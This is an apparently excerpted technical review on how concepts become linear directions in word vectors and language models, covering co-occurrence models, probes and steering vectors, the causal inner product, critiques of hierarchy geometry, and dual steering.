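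For example, let royalty have strength 0.5 and gender 0.8. "King" and "queen" share royalty but differ in gender, so they co-occur 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.3 times as often as they would by chance. "King" and "man" differ in royalty but share gender, so they co-occur 0.5 × 1.8 = 0.9 times as often as they would by chance.

The logarithm turns the product over attributes into a sum. If α_k(w) is the value of attribute k for word w, then

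PMI(w, w′) = constant + Σ_k g_k α_k(w) α_k(w′), where g_k = ½ log [(1 + s_k)/(1 − s_k)]

Apart from the constant, this is the inner product of two vectors whose k-th coordinates are √g_k α_k(w) and √g_k α_k(w′). Switching a word from male to female changes only the gender coordinate, always by 2√g_k. In the example this is about 2.1, both from "man" to "woman" and from "king" to "queen". All analogies are then exact parallelograms, whatever the strengths. The independence of the attributes therefore implies the premise that Pennington and colleagues and Arora and colleagues assumed.

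The model also explains how the number of dimensions affects analogies. Any symmetric table can be written as a weighted sum of patterns over the vocabulary, where the patterns are called eigenvectors and the weights eigenvalues. A d-dimensional least-squares fit keeps the d patterns with the largest positive eigenvalues. For the table of ratios p(w, w′)/(p(w) p(w′)), without the logarithm, the patterns are single attributes and products of attributes. With n equally balanced attributes, each pattern's eigenvalue is 2ⁿ times the product of its attributes' strengths.

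With three attributes of strengths 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, the constant pattern has eigenvalue 8 and the single attributes have eigenvalues 7.2, 6.4 and 0.8. The product of the two strongest attributes has eigenvalue 5.76, so a four-dimensional fit includes this product and leaves out the weakest attribute. The product is an interaction, so including it breaks the parallelogram. The PMI table has no product patterns and at most n + 1 nonzero eigenvalues, so extra dimensions do no harm.

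Korchinski and colleagues tested these predictions on Wikipedia text, using 10,000 words and a standard set of 19,544 analogies. Vectors based on the logarithm solved more analogies than vectors based on the raw ratios, and their accuracy levelled off as the number of dimensions increased, as the model predicts. The researchers added 0.01 to each ratio before taking the logarithm to avoid infinite values.

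The attribute patterns are also hard to disturb because every word in the vocabulary contributes to them. In a simulation with 12 attributes, Korchinski and colleagues kept only 15% of the 4,096 possible words and added noise to their co-occurrences, and the analogies still worked. With n attributes, deleting all co-occurrences between words that differ only in gender changes the table by an amount of order √(2ⁿ), while the eigenvalues are of order 2ⁿ. For n = 12, √(2ⁿ) is 64 and 2ⁿ is 4,096. The same deletion in the Wikipedia data reduced accuracy only slightly, which agrees with the experiment of Chiang and colleagues.

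These tests count an analogy as solved if the right word is nearest to the predicted point, which can happen even when the parallelogram is badly distorted. Karkada and colleagues measured the vector differences directly for several types of word pair, with about 30 pairs of each type. Within each type, the differences resembled one shared vector plus random noise, so concept directions in real word vectors are approximate. Adding dimensions at first strengthened the shared part but later added mostly noise. Korchinski and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not fit words with several meanings, such as "bank", or attributes arranged in hierarchies.

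### When an attribute is a circle

Regular co-occurrence does not always produce a single direction. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, studied attributes such as the time of year. In Wikipedia, how often two months co-occur, relative to chance, depends mainly on how far apart they are. The simplest PMI of this kind is cos(a − b), where a and b are the months' angles on a yearly circle. Since

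cos(a − b) = cos a cos b + sin a sin b

the vectors (cos a, sin a) and (cos b, sin b) reproduce it, and they lie on a circle. The step from January to February then points in the opposite direction to the step from July to August, so "one month later" has no concept direction.

The same paper found circles of months in word vectors and inside large language models. The circle in the word vectors remained when the researchers removed all co-occurrences between months, because seasonal words such as "ski" and "beach" carry the same information. The softmax argument is consistent with this result, since the log-odds of successive months do not stay in a fixed positive proportion.

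### From a table to a network

A language model replaces the neighbour c with the whole preceding text x, and the stored vector v(c) with a computed vector λ(x). The token vectors γ(y) are still stored in a table, so the argument for parallel differences still applies to them, but the log-odds must now be proportional for every preceding text rather than for every neighbouring word.

These conditions differ because a co-occurrence probability averages over many texts. Suppose a neighbour word appears equally often in two kinds of text. Royalty and femaleness each have probability 0.9 in the first kind and 0.1 in the second. They are independent within each kind, so their interaction there is zero. After averaging, "queen" and "man" each have probability 0.41, while "king" and "woman" each have 0.09, so the interaction is about 3.0. Co-occurrence counts can therefore violate the condition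 even when every text satisfies it. Averaging can also cancel interactions that exist in individual texts, so success with word vectors does not establish the premise for language models.

Training also differs. Word2vec can use counts of how often two words co-occur, but most long texts occur only once, so their next-token probabilities cannot come from counting. The network has to generalise from other texts, and each λ(x) cannot be set separately because all texts share the same weights. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) extends the analysis of word tables to next-token prediction and describes concepts as principal components of the training data's statistics. But it derives these results for a simplified model, and notes that the training of even two-layer networks is generally too complex to solve exactly.

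With word vectors, both sides of the inner product represent words, so the same attributes can explain u and v. In a language model, γ(y) represents a token and λ(x) represents a whole text, so deriving directions among context vectors requires explaining how a text reveals its concepts. Later hidden-concept models provide this explanation.

A network can also give the same word different vectors in different texts. A word table has only one vector for "May", which mixes the month with the verb. Karkada and colleagues found that when a prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, a language model's vectors for the months come closer to forming a circle from layer to layer. Their theory covers only fixed word vectors, and they leave this effect unexplained.

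## Concept directions in token vectors and in context vectors

In a language model, a concept could have a direction among the token vectors, which the model stores, or among the context vectors, which it computes. Park and colleagues define a direction of each kind. They prove that the direction among token vectors works as a probe and the direction among context vectors as a steering vector. Their proofs assume that these directions exist and do not explain why a trained model would have them.

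### Two definitions

A concept W has a token direction γ_W if, for every counterfactual pair of W, the difference between the two token vectors is a positive multiple of γ_W, as in the log-odds argument.

The definition of the context direction for gender, λ_W, uses pairs of texts x₀ and x₁, such as one about a king and the same text about a queen. Compared with x₀, x₁ must make a female next word more likely without changing any causally separable concept, such as language. For language, this means that the share of French words among female next words must be the same after both texts, and so must the share among male next words. Gender has a context direction if λ(x₁) − λ(x₀) is a positive multiple of λ_W for every such pair.

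### The token direction as a probe

Suppose gender has a token direction. Then γ("queen") − γ("king") = αγ_W for some positive number α, and the log-odds identity gives

log p("queen"|x)/p("king"|x) = λ(x)·(γ("queen") − γ("king")) = α λ(x)·γ_W

The number α can vary across gender pairs but not across texts, so γ_W is the weight vector of a linear probe that has no constant term and works for every gender pair (Park and colleagues, Theorem 2.2).

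### The context direction as a steering vector

Suppose that language also has a token direction, γ_Z, and write δ for λ(x₁) − λ(x₀), where x₀ and x₁ meet the conditions above. Moving from x₀ to x₁ changes the log-odds of "queen" against "king" by a positive multiple of δ·γ_W. It changes the log-odds of "roi" against "king" by a positive multiple of δ·γ_Z. By the definition, the gender log-odds must rise and the language log-odds must stay the same. Since δ is a positive multiple of λ_W,

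λ_W·γ_W > 0 and λ_W·γ_Z = 0

This is Lemma 2.4. The proof applies the conditions within one set of four tokens at a time, such as "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine".

Theorem 2.5 follows from the effect of adding cλ_W to any context vector. The log-odds of "roi" against "king" changes by a multiple of cλ_W·γ_Z, which is zero. The log-odds of "queen" against "king" changes by a positive multiple of cλ_W·γ_W, so it rises linearly with c. The theorem covers only log-odds within counterfactual pairs, so steering towards "female" could still make an unrelated word such as "throne" more or less likely.

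For example, let d = 2 and place "king" at (0, 0), "roi" at (1, 0), "queen" at (1, 1) and "reine" at (2, 1). The token direction is (1, 1) for gender and (1, 0) for English⇒French. The context direction for gender must have a zero inner product with (1, 0) and a positive one with (1, 1), so it is (0, 1). Adding (0, 1) to a context vector raises the gender log-odds by 1 and does not change the language log-odds. Adding the token direction (1, 1) raises the gender log-odds by 2 but also raises the log-odds of French by 1. The two directions for gender coincide only if the token directions for gender and language are at right angles.

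Lemma 2.4 also has a converse. Suppose d − 1 concepts are causally separable from gender, and their token directions together with γ_W span the space. Then the equations λ_W·γ_Z = 0 restrict λ_W to a line, and the condition λ_W·γ_W > 0 determines its sign. An explanation of token directions would therefore explain context directions too. For a model with d = 4,096, however, this requires 4,095 such concepts, all with exact token directions.

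### Tests on LLaMA-2

In 2024, Park and colleagues looked for token directions in LLaMA-2 7B, which has d = 4,096 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. They tested 27 concepts, including verb forms, plurals, gender, capital letters and four pairs of languages. The number of counterfactual pairs ranged from 4 for pronoun⇒possessive ("he", "his") to 63 for noun⇒plural.

The researchers could use only single-token words, which excluded "princess" because LLaMA-2 splits it into "prin" and "cess". Some tokens also have several uses, which adds noise that they could not remove. For example, "est" is both a French word and the first token of "estuary".

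For each pair, they averaged the differences of the concept's other pairs and measured how far that pair's own difference pointed along this average. They took the same measurement for 100,000 random word pairs. For 26 of the 27 concepts, the counterfactual pairs aligned with the average much better than the random pairs did. The exception was thing⇒part, with pairs such as "bus" and "seats". Under the log-odds argument, this may be because a text that makes "seats" more likely than "bus" need not make the parts of other things more likely than their wholes.

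Leaving out each pair matters because an average always aligns somewhat with the differences that went into it. Random differences in 4,096 dimensions are nearly at right angles to any given direction, so even a modest shared component stands out. The test therefore shows that the differences share a component, but they may still be far from parallel. The shared component also may not always be the intended relation. Thing⇒colour, with pairs such as "ant" and "black", passed the test, perhaps because all its second words are colours. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a LessWrong post, adds that one pair can fit several concepts. "King" and "queen" also differ in their first letter and in their rank in a deck of cards. Averaging over many pairs reduces this problem.

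Park and colleagues tested the token direction as a probe on passages of random length from French and Spanish Wikipedia. The French⇒Spanish direction had mostly negative inner products with the context vectors of the French passages and positive ones with those of the Spanish passages. The male⇒female direction did not separate the two languages. Any model that predicts French words in French text must give negative values for individual word pairs, but the experiment also showed that an average over 35 pairs works across varied passages.

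Pairs of texts that differ in only one concept are hard to find, so the researchers computed context directions from the token directions instead of measuring them from texts. To do this, they used an estimate of the causal inner product, a rescaling that makes separable concepts perpendicular. They then added these vectors to the context vectors of 15 texts after which "king" was the most likely next word, such as "Arthur was a legendary". The male⇒female vector raised the log-odds of "queen" against "king" and barely changed those of "King" against "king". The lower⇒upper vector raised the log-odds of "King" against "king" and barely changed those of "queen" against "king".

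Adding any fixed vector shifts a pair's log-odds by the same amount in every text, so the informative result is that the shift was large for the target pair and small for the other pair.

The effect on the most likely word varied between texts. After "Long live the", the smallest dose of the male⇒female vector already put "Queen" first. After "The prince matured and eventually became the", "queen" came first only at the third of four doses. After "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a", even the largest dose put "woman" first and "queen" second. This is consistent with Theorem 2.5, because a vector that changes only gender would leave "woman" ahead of "queen" if "woman" was already the more likely of the two after that text.

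### Concepts without an opposite

The definitions above do not cover concepts without counterfactual pairs, such as "is an animal". *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) extends the theory to these concepts, starting from what a steering vector should do. A steering vector for "is an animal" should make animal words more likely without changing the relative probabilities of different kinds of animal, such as mammals and birds.

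For single words, the requirement on such a vector ℓ means that adding ℓ to a context vector must not change the log-odds of "dog" against "cat", so ℓ·(γ("dog") − γ("cat")) = 0. All animal words therefore have the same inner product with ℓ, and by the same reasoning all other words share a second, lower value. Adding one fixed vector to every token vector does not change any probability, so the lower value can be set to zero. The gap between the two values, b, gives the concept a strength as well as a direction. Park and colleagues make b the length of the concept's vector.

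Suppose the next word after some text is "dog" with probability 0.3, "cat" with 0.1, "car" with 0.4 and "flower" with 0.2. If steering raises the logits of the animal words by 1.1, their odds against the other words triple, and the probabilities become about 0.50, 0.17, 0.22 and 0.11. "Dog" is still three times as likely as "cat", and "car" is still twice as likely as "flower".

Because the vectors have defined lengths, subtracting one from another has a clear meaning. The "bird" vector minus the "mammal" vector steers from mammals to birds. For a category with several values, such as mammal, bird, fish and reptile, the vectors form the corners of a shape. If a model can produce every mix of probabilities for three values, their corners must form a triangle. If they lay on one line, moving along it could not change the probability of fish without also changing the odds of mammals against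 birds.

Park and colleagues tested these ideas on Google's Gemma-2B with WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy of meanings. For each of 593 noun concepts and 364 verb concepts, they estimated a vector from 70% of the concept's words and tested it on the rest. On a scale where 1 marks full membership in the concept and 0 marks none, the held-out words scored close to 1 on average and random words close to 0. When the researchers shuffled the token vectors among the words, the held-out words also scored close to 0. Results for LLaMA-3 8B were similar.

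They also measured how a steering vector of length 1 changed the log-odds of the intended contrast and of a narrower contrast that should stay the same. The table gives means and standard deviations over pairs of words.

| Steering vector | Change in the intended log-odds | Narrower contrast | Change in its log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| plant⇒animal | 5.1 ± 1.2 | mammal⇒reptile | −0.1 ± 1.2 |
| fluid⇒solid | 9.8 ± 1.1 | crystal⇒food | 0.4 ± 1.5 |
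| scientist⇒contestant | 14.4 ± 0.9 | athlete⇒player | −0.2 ± 1.1 |

The narrower contrasts hardly change on average, but the standard deviation of 1.2 means that the odds between a particular mammal and a particular reptile often change by a factor of three or more. Under the exact theory, the odds would not change for any pair. The measurements also include the words the researchers used to estimate the vectors, so they do not test how well steering extends to new words.

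### Hierarchies and right angles

The same requirement predicts how the vectors of broad and narrow concepts relate. Steering towards "animal" must not change the odds of mammals against other animals. In the rescaled space of the causal inner product, the "animal" vector is therefore perpendicular to the difference between the "mammal" and "animal" vectors. The "mammal" vector is then the "animal" vector plus a perpendicular part. Likewise, the direction from plants to animals is perpendicular to the direction from mammals to birds.

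In Gemma-2B, the cosine between a parent's vector and the step from parent to child was close to 0 across the WordNet nouns, as predicted. But random vectors in 2,048 dimensions are also nearly perpendicular, with cosines typically about 0.02. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry* reports that made-up categories of unrelated words gave similar right angles and shapes, as did untrained token vectors.

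Park and colleagues added controls to a later version of their paper. When they replaced the parent with a random concept, the cosine was no longer close to 0. Shuffled token vectors still gave right angles at first, because every mammal word also counts as an animal word. This overlap alone makes the step from the "animal" average to the "mammal" average nearly perpendicular to the "animal" average. The researchers removed this effect by drawing a separate 70% of the words for each concept. The shuffled vectors then gave clearly negative cosines, while the cosines for the real vectors stayed near 0, so the right angles partly reflect word meanings. The shapes are weaker evidence, since almost any small set of vectors in so many dimensions forms the corners of such a shape.

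Park and colleagues say they describe the structure of linear representations and do not try to justify their existence. Nava and Wyart (2026) propose a cause in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*. They assume that words closer together in WordNet's hierarchy co-occur more often, and confirm that this holds on average in real text. Under this assumption, they prove that the strongest patterns in word2vec-type word vectors separate broad branches, such as plants and animals, and weaker patterns separate finer branches, such as birds and fish.

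Gemma-2B's token vectors matched this order much better than shuffled vectors did. Vectors computed from the co-occurrence model alone also reproduced the near-right angles between a parent's vector and the steps from that parent to its children. Those angles are not exactly 90 degrees even without noise, so approximate right angles do not show that a language model has a special mechanism for hierarchies. The proof covers only word tables, and Nava and Wyart leave transformer training as an open problem.

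The WordNet tests cover only token vectors and single-token words. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, studied longer names at intermediate layers. They fitted linear maps between the vectors of a member and its category, such as "Osaka" and "Japan", and tested them on unseen branches of each hierarchy. In Llama 3.1 8B, the method's accuracy in picking the right category ranged from 52% for research topics to 93% for organisations. Steering with the resulting vectors made the new category more likely than the old one in 35 to 67% of cases. These results are evidence of linear structure inside the network, but the researchers do not derive that structure from the softmax.

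### Concepts as sets of attributes

Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, describes a concept by its attributes instead of its member words. Each attribute, such as "has feathers" or "lays eggs", has a direction and a threshold. An object has the attribute if its vector's component in that direction reaches the threshold. A concept is the region where all its attributes hold, so adding "can hunt" to the attributes of a bird gives a narrower concept with a smaller region.

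Concepts ordered by which contains which form a lattice, meaning that any two concepts have a broadest concept that falls under both (their meet) and a narrowest concept that covers both (their join). Xiong proves that thresholds on attribute directions always produce such a lattice. This follows from a standard result about any table of objects and yes-or-no attributes, so it would hold for random vectors too. Whether the thresholds sort real objects correctly is an empirical question.

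Xiong tested this on WordNet's animal, plant, food, event and cognition terms in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The attribute labels came from GPT-4o. Each object's vector was the average of the last-layer vectors for the tokens of its name and synonyms, so it differs from λ(x). Attribute directions recovered the labels with F1 scores of 70 to 83%, compared with 45 to 50% for random directions (F1 combines precision and recall). Scores were lower, at 57 to 77%, for inferring which concepts fall under which others. For plants in Mistral-7B, a simpler method based on averages scored higher, at 60.5% against 57.1%.

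The examples of meets and joins are mixed. The join of "dog" and "wolf" gave sensible broader terms such as "canine" and "predator". Their meet should contain only things that are both dogs and wolves, but the top results included "puppy", "terrier" and "beagle".

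## What the softmax leaves open: angles, distances and probabilities

A model's predictions do not determine the angles between its concept directions. Two models can give the same probabilities for every text while the directions for gender and language are perpendicular in one and 45 degrees apart in the other. Cosine similarity measures the angle between two vectors, so using it to compare concepts needs a justification beyond the model's predictions.

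### Same predictions, different angles

Take any invertible d × d matrix A and any fixed vector b, and change all of a model's vectors as follows:

γ(y) → Aγ(y) + b

λ(x) → (A⁻¹)ᵀλ(x)

The new logit of token y is

(A⁻¹)ᵀλ(x)·(Aγ(y) + b) = λ(x)·γ(y) + (A⁻¹)ᵀλ(x)·b

The last term depends on the text but not on the token, so it cancels in the softmax and leaves every probability unchanged. Park and colleagues point out that the training objective depends on the vectors only through these probabilities. The objective therefore does not favor one version of the vectors over another.

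In the earlier steering example, "king" is at (0, 0), "roi" at (1, 0), "queen" at (1, 1) and "reine" at (2, 1). The token directions are (1, 1) for gender and (1, 0) for English⇒French, and their cosine is 0.71. If A turns each token vector (u, v) into (u − v, v), the tokens move to the corners of a square, with "queen" at (0, 1) and "reine" at (1, 1), and the two directions become perpendicular. "Queen" was closer to "roi" than to "king", and now it is closer to "king". A context vector (0.5, 1.2) becomes (0.5, 1.7), and the four logits stay at 0, 0.5, 1.7 and 2.2.

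Parallel differences stay parallel because A multiplies all of them, so this does not affect the log-odds argument for concept directions. The inner product of a context vector with a token difference also stays the same, since it is a log-odds. But the probabilities do not determine the angle between two token directions or between two context directions. Even without A, adding the same very long vector b to every token vector pushes all their cosines towards 1 and leaves their differences unchanged.

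### The causal inner product

To choose among these versions, Park and colleagues require the token directions of causally separable concepts, such as gender and language, to be perpendicular. They replace the ordinary inner product u·v with u·Mv, where M is a symmetric matrix and u·Mu is positive for every nonzero u. They call this a causal inner product if γ_W·Mγ_Z = 0 for every pair of causally separable concepts W and Z.

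Such a product turns token directions into context directions. The vector Mγ_W has a positive inner product with γ_W and a zero inner product with the token direction of every concept separable from W. Given enough separable concepts, only the context direction λ_W has both properties, so Mγ_W points along λ_W. Park and colleagues used this to compute steering vectors for LLaMA-2 from pairs of words.

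To find M, suppose that d mutually separable concepts have token directions that span the space. If we scale each direction to length 1 under M and make these vectors the columns of a matrix G, then GᵀMG is the identity matrix, so M⁻¹ = GGᵀ. Nobody has a list of 4,096 such concepts, so Park and colleagues instead assume that if a token is drawn uniformly at random from the vocabulary, its inner products with the context directions of separable concepts are independent. Knowing that a random word is French, for instance, barely helps to predict whether it refers to a man or a woman. They use the vocabulary because the two might well be correlated in running text.

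The proof needs only zero correlation. The columns of MG are the context directions, so if Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the token vectors,

(MG)ᵀ Cov(γ) MG = V

where V has the variances on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying by G on the left and Gᵀ on the right gives Cov(γ) = GVGᵀ. If every variance is 1, this equals GGᵀ, which is M⁻¹, and therefore

M = Cov(γ)⁻¹

The theory does not require the variances to be 1. M has d(d+1)/2 independent entries, and making d concepts perpendicular fixes d(d−1)/2 of them, which leaves d free, one scale for each concept. Park and colleagues say they have no principle for choosing these scales and use 1 for simplicity. Other choices would keep the separable concepts perpendicular but change the cosines between concepts that overlap, so a cosine of 0.4 partly reflects this choice.

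In the example with "king" at (0, 0), the rows of Cov(γ) are (0.5, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.25), and those of its inverse are (4, −4) and (−4, 8). Multiplying the gender direction (1, 1) by this inverse gives (0, 4), which is perpendicular to the language direction and parallel to the context direction for gender, (0, 1), as the theory predicts. The calculation gives this result because the vocabulary contains each combination of gender and language exactly once. Without "reine", the same calculation gives the two token directions a cosine of 0.5. Real vocabularies have such gaps. LLaMA-2, for example, has no token for "princess".

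Using M has the same effect as whitening the token vectors, which means subtracting their mean and multiplying by Cov(γ)^(−1/2). After whitening, the ordinary inner product equals the causal one. The resulting cosines between token directions don't depend on A or b, because Cov(γ) changes along with the vectors. Experiments are still needed to show whether these cosines reflect meaning.

In LLaMA-2, most pairs of the 27 concepts that Park and colleagues tested were close to perpendicular under this product. The exceptions were mainly between two verb-form concepts or between two language pairs. Shared words may explain part of this overlap. Even if "add", "adds" and "adding" had perpendicular vectors of equal length, the steps from "add" to "adds" and from "add" to "adding" would have a cosine of 0.5. The overlap between lower⇒upper and most of the language pairs is harder to explain this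 way. Park and colleagues suggest that it reflects spelling rules, since German capitalises all nouns.

The ordinary inner product also made most separable concepts nearly perpendicular in LLaMA-2, which surprised Park and colleagues. They suggest that initialisation or training may favour token vectors that spread about equally in all directions. But under the ordinary inner product, frequent⇒infrequent overlapped with many unrelated concepts. In Gemma-2B, the ordinary inner product did not capture the concepts' relations at all, while the causal inner product still did. Park and colleagues also checked that context directions computed with M give uncorrelated readings across the vocabulary. This adds no independent evidence, because with M = Cov(γ)⁻¹ the covariance of two readings is the causal inner product itself.

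### Would any vectors pass these tests?

Near-perpendicular vectors are weak evidence if almost any vectors would be near-perpendicular. In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues raise this objection to the causal inner product and to the later work on hierarchies. They reran the hierarchy experiments with the original code on new sets of words. One set grouped emotion words under headings such as joy ("mirth", "bliss") and sadness ("anguish", "melancholy"). They expected joy and sadness, as opposites, to point in opposite directions, but the plots showed them as perpendicular. They also tested nonsense categories, each made up of about 100 unrelated words such as "toaster", "penguin" and "submarine", and got similar results.

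Their explanation starts from a model with at least as many dimensions as tokens. There, whitening can make all token vectors perpendicular to each other, and any invented hierarchy then has the predicted right angles. Suppose the vocabulary is the letters a to f, and call a, b and c "bleggs" and a alone a "lant". Give every whitened token vector length 1. Under Park and colleagues' rule for lengths, the "blegg" vector is the average of the vectors for a, b and c, and the "lant" vector is the vector for a. The inner product of "blegg" with the step from "blegg" to "lant" is 1/3 − 1/3 = 0, although the categories mean nothing. (The post uses the sum of the three vectors instead of the average, and for the sum this right angle fails.)

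Gemma-2B has about 256,000 tokens and 2,048 dimensions, so whitening cannot make all its token vectors perpendicular. But random vectors in that many dimensions are already nearly perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 0.02 (1/√2,048), and Golechha and colleagues conclude that a right angle is informative only if the cosine is clearly smaller than that. They make a similar point about the shapes that categories form, since a few vectors enclose no volume in so many dimensions.

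In the comments on a shorter version of the post, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, one of the hierarchy paper's researchers conceded that the original experiments lacked sufficient baselines and pointed to the new controls with random parents and shuffled vectors. The researcher also said that the plot of joy and sadness used only the vectors for sadness and for emotions in general. Since nobody had estimated a vector for joy, the plot could not show the angle between joy and sadness. According to the post's author, the research team also argued by email that some texts make both "sad" and "joy" more likely. If so, the concepts may be separable and need not be opposites.

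In the theory of Park and colleagues, the vector for steering from sadness to joy is the "joy" vector minus the "sadness" vector. Its negative steers from joy to sadness, whatever the angle between the two vectors. So the theory allows steering both ways even when opposites are perpendicular, which Golechha and colleagues worry is impossible. Perpendicularity does rule out using the negative of the "sadness" vector as a vector for joy.

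The controls support a narrower claim than the original. In Gemma-2B, the vectors for siblings in the WordNet hierarchy, such as mammals and birds, had substantial cosines, but shuffling the token vectors made them nearly perpendicular. Random vectors would not produce this overlap, so it is better evidence of meaning than the right angles are. Nava and Wyart found the same coarse-to-fine ordering of WordNet's branches in Gemma's token vectors with and without whitening, so whitening does not create all the structure.

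A reader of the shorter post drew words at random from Gemma's vocabulary, in case ChatGPT's "random" words were not random enough. These words still formed the corners of a shape, but they lay closer to the centre than the animal words did. The researcher from the hierarchy paper replied that the theory also predicts that each category's tokens should cluster at its own corner. In practice, they were somewhat dispersed.

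### Constant log-odds, changing probabilities

Even a perfect causal inner product would not give full control over a model's output, because the steering theorem covers only the log-odds within counterfactual pairs. Park and colleagues correct their earlier emphasis on these log-odds in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, writing that "logit differences are not probabilities".

Suppose that after "He is my" a model gives "father" a probability of 0.4, "mother" 0.1 and "friend" 0.5. Steering towards female should move probability from "father" to "mother" and leave the probability of "friend" unchanged. The table compares two ways of raising the log-odds of "mother" against "father" by 2.

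| | "father" | "mother" | "friend" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before steering | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Lower the logit of "father" by 2 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.76 |
| Keep "friend" at 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.50 |

The last row requires lowering the logit of "father" by 0.82 and raising that of "mother" by 1.18. If the probabilities before steering had instead been 0.1 for "father" and 0.4 for "mother", the required changes would be −1.81 and +0.19. A fixed steering vector changes the logits by the same amounts in every text, so it cannot keep "friend" at 0.5 in both cases.

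### A distance based on predictions

Park and colleagues therefore measure the distance between two context vectors with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between their predicted token distributions, P and Q. This is the average of log[P(y)/Q(y)] over tokens y drawn from P. Unlike ordinary distance, it depends only on probabilities, so it is the same for all choices of A and b.

Their dual map assigns to each context vector the average token vector under the model's prediction:

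φ(λ) = E[γ|λ] = Σ_y p(y|x)γ(y)

If "king" and "queen" each have probability 0.5, for example, φ(λ) is the midpoint between their token vectors. When the differences of token vectors span the space, no two context vectors have the same φ, so φ is a second set of coordinates for the same predictions. It appears in the KL divergence from the prediction at λ to the prediction at another context vector λ′:

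KL = log Z(λ′) − log Z(λ) − φ(λ)·(λ′ − λ)

This follows from writing out log[P(y)/Q(y)] with the softmax and averaging over y, which turns γ(y) into φ(λ).

Moving in a straight line gives different results in the two sets of coordinates. Halfway between two context vectors, each token's probability is proportional to the square root of the product of its two original probabilities. A token with probabilities 0.64 and 0.0001 then has a weight of 0.008, while a token with 0.1 in both has a weight of 0.1, so tokens that fit both texts gain relative to those that fit only one. Halfway between two values of φ, the prediction is approximately an even mixture of the two original predictions, so tokens that fit either text keep much of their probability. In an image-matching model, Park and colleagues found that the midpoint between the context vectors for the captions "a black dog" and "a white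 dog" gave images of a black-and-white dog a much higher probability than either caption did.

### Dual steering

A common way to steer is to train a probe w and add a multiple of it to λ(x). But probes and context vectors respond differently to a change of coordinates, so the effect of adding one to the other depends on an arbitrary choice. A probe changes in the same way as a difference of token vectors. Since φ is an average of token vectors, adding w to φ does not have this problem. Park and colleagues call this dual steering:

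φ(λ_new) = φ(λ_old) + t·w

They prove that it changes the prediction as little as possible. Among all context vectors for which the probe gives a chosen reading c, take the one whose prediction has the smallest KL divergence from the original. The gradient of this divergence with respect to λ is φ(λ) − φ(λ_old). At the minimum, the gradient must be perpendicular to every movement that keeps the reading at c, so it is a multiple of w.

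A second part of the theorem concerns unrelated concepts. It assumes that the probe's reading determines the concept's probability exactly and that the predictions are concept-factorizable, with the same odds in every counterfactual pair. The divergence then splits into two terms:

KL = (original probability of all pairs) × (change in the concept) + (change in everything else)

Here both changes are KL divergences. The choice of c fixes the first term, so minimising the total minimises the change in everything else. If we swap the old and new predictions, as in the corresponding analysis of adding a vector to λ, the first term contains the new probability of the pairs. Moving probability from words like "father" and "mother" to words like "friend" can then shrink that term.

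Dual steering must take small steps, because φ can only be an average of token vectors and a large step may leave the region of possible averages. For a small step, the change in φ is approximately Cov[γ|λ] times the change in λ, where Cov[γ|λ] is the covariance of the token vectors under the current prediction. The step in λ therefore has direction Cov[γ|λ]⁻¹w. The causal inner product gives a direction of the same form, Cov(γ)⁻¹γ_W, but computes the covariance over the whole vocabulary with equal weights. This matches the first dual step for a model that assigns all tokens equal probability, whereas dual steering recomputes the covariance for each text and each step.

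If only "father" and "uncle" have any probability, their covariance contains no variation in gender and has no inverse. Park and colleagues first spread the probability over more tokens, then add a small multiple of the identity matrix to the covariance. Adding the identity matrix makes the method workable but also makes it partly dependent on the choice of coordinates again.

### Results in Gemma-3-4B and MetaCLIP-2

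Park and colleagues tested the method on Google's language model Gemma-3-4B and on MetaCLIP-2, which matches captions with images. For Gemma they used more than 300 token pairs for verb-form changes and English⇒French, with contexts from 10,000 web texts. They built each probe by taking the difference in average λ, or in average φ, between contexts with one value of the concept and contexts with the other. They compared dual steering with adding the same vector directly to λ.

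Both methods raised the target concept's probability to nearly 1, but along the way dual steering generally kept the total probability of the counterfactual pairs steadier, changed the distribution over other concepts less, and better preserved the ranking of the alternatives. One text ended "what it costs US taxpayers to build and", and the aim was to change the next verb to the third person. Dual steering moved probability from "maintain" and "operate" to "maintains" and "operates", while direct addition moved much of it to the word "to" at intermediate steps. In MetaCLIP-2, the researchers steered the caption "a photo of one cat" towards dogs. Direct addition at first ranked an image of a cat and a dog together highest, whereas dual steering went from cat images to the matching dog images.

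Direct addition did better when the vector was a difference of average context vectors, which transforms the same way as λ. With this vector, it often kept the total probability of the pairs stable and changed the distribution over other concepts little, though the ranking of alternatives could still shift. Some of the damage in the other tests was therefore due to the choice of vector.

The theorem's assumption about the probe did not hold exactly. At the same probe reading, the target concept usually had a lower probability in contexts produced by dual steering than in natural contexts, so the reading alone did not determine that probability. The guarantee of minimal side effects is therefore only approximate in these models.

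## A generative model with hidden yes-or-no concepts

The log-odds argument starts from concepts that shift next-token probabilities in a regular way, but it does not explain why text would contain them. Jiang and colleagues address this question with a generative model, a mathematical description of how text could arise. In their latent conditional model, hidden concepts underlie both a text and its next token. Each concept is a separate variable, whereas Arora and colleagues' model uses a single topic vector.

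### Concepts, tokens and contexts

The model has m concepts, each with the value 0 or 1. One concept might be whether a person is a commoner or royal, and another whether the person is male or female. A setting gives a value to every concept, so there are 2^m settings, each with its own probability. The concepts may depend on one another, and lines between them in a graph represent these dependencies. Once the values of a concept's neighbours in the graph are known, the remaining concepts give no further information about it.

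Each setting of the concepts has its own token. With royalty and gender as the only concepts, the four tokens are "man", "woman", "king" and "queen". This one-to-one map simplifies the proofs because it gives every token a counterfactual partner for every concept. But it is unrealistic, since LLaMA-2's 32,000 tokens could cover every setting of at most 14 concepts (15 concepts have 32,768 settings). *I Predict Therefore I Am* (Liu, Gong and colleagues, 2025) uses a later model that drops the one-to-one requirement.

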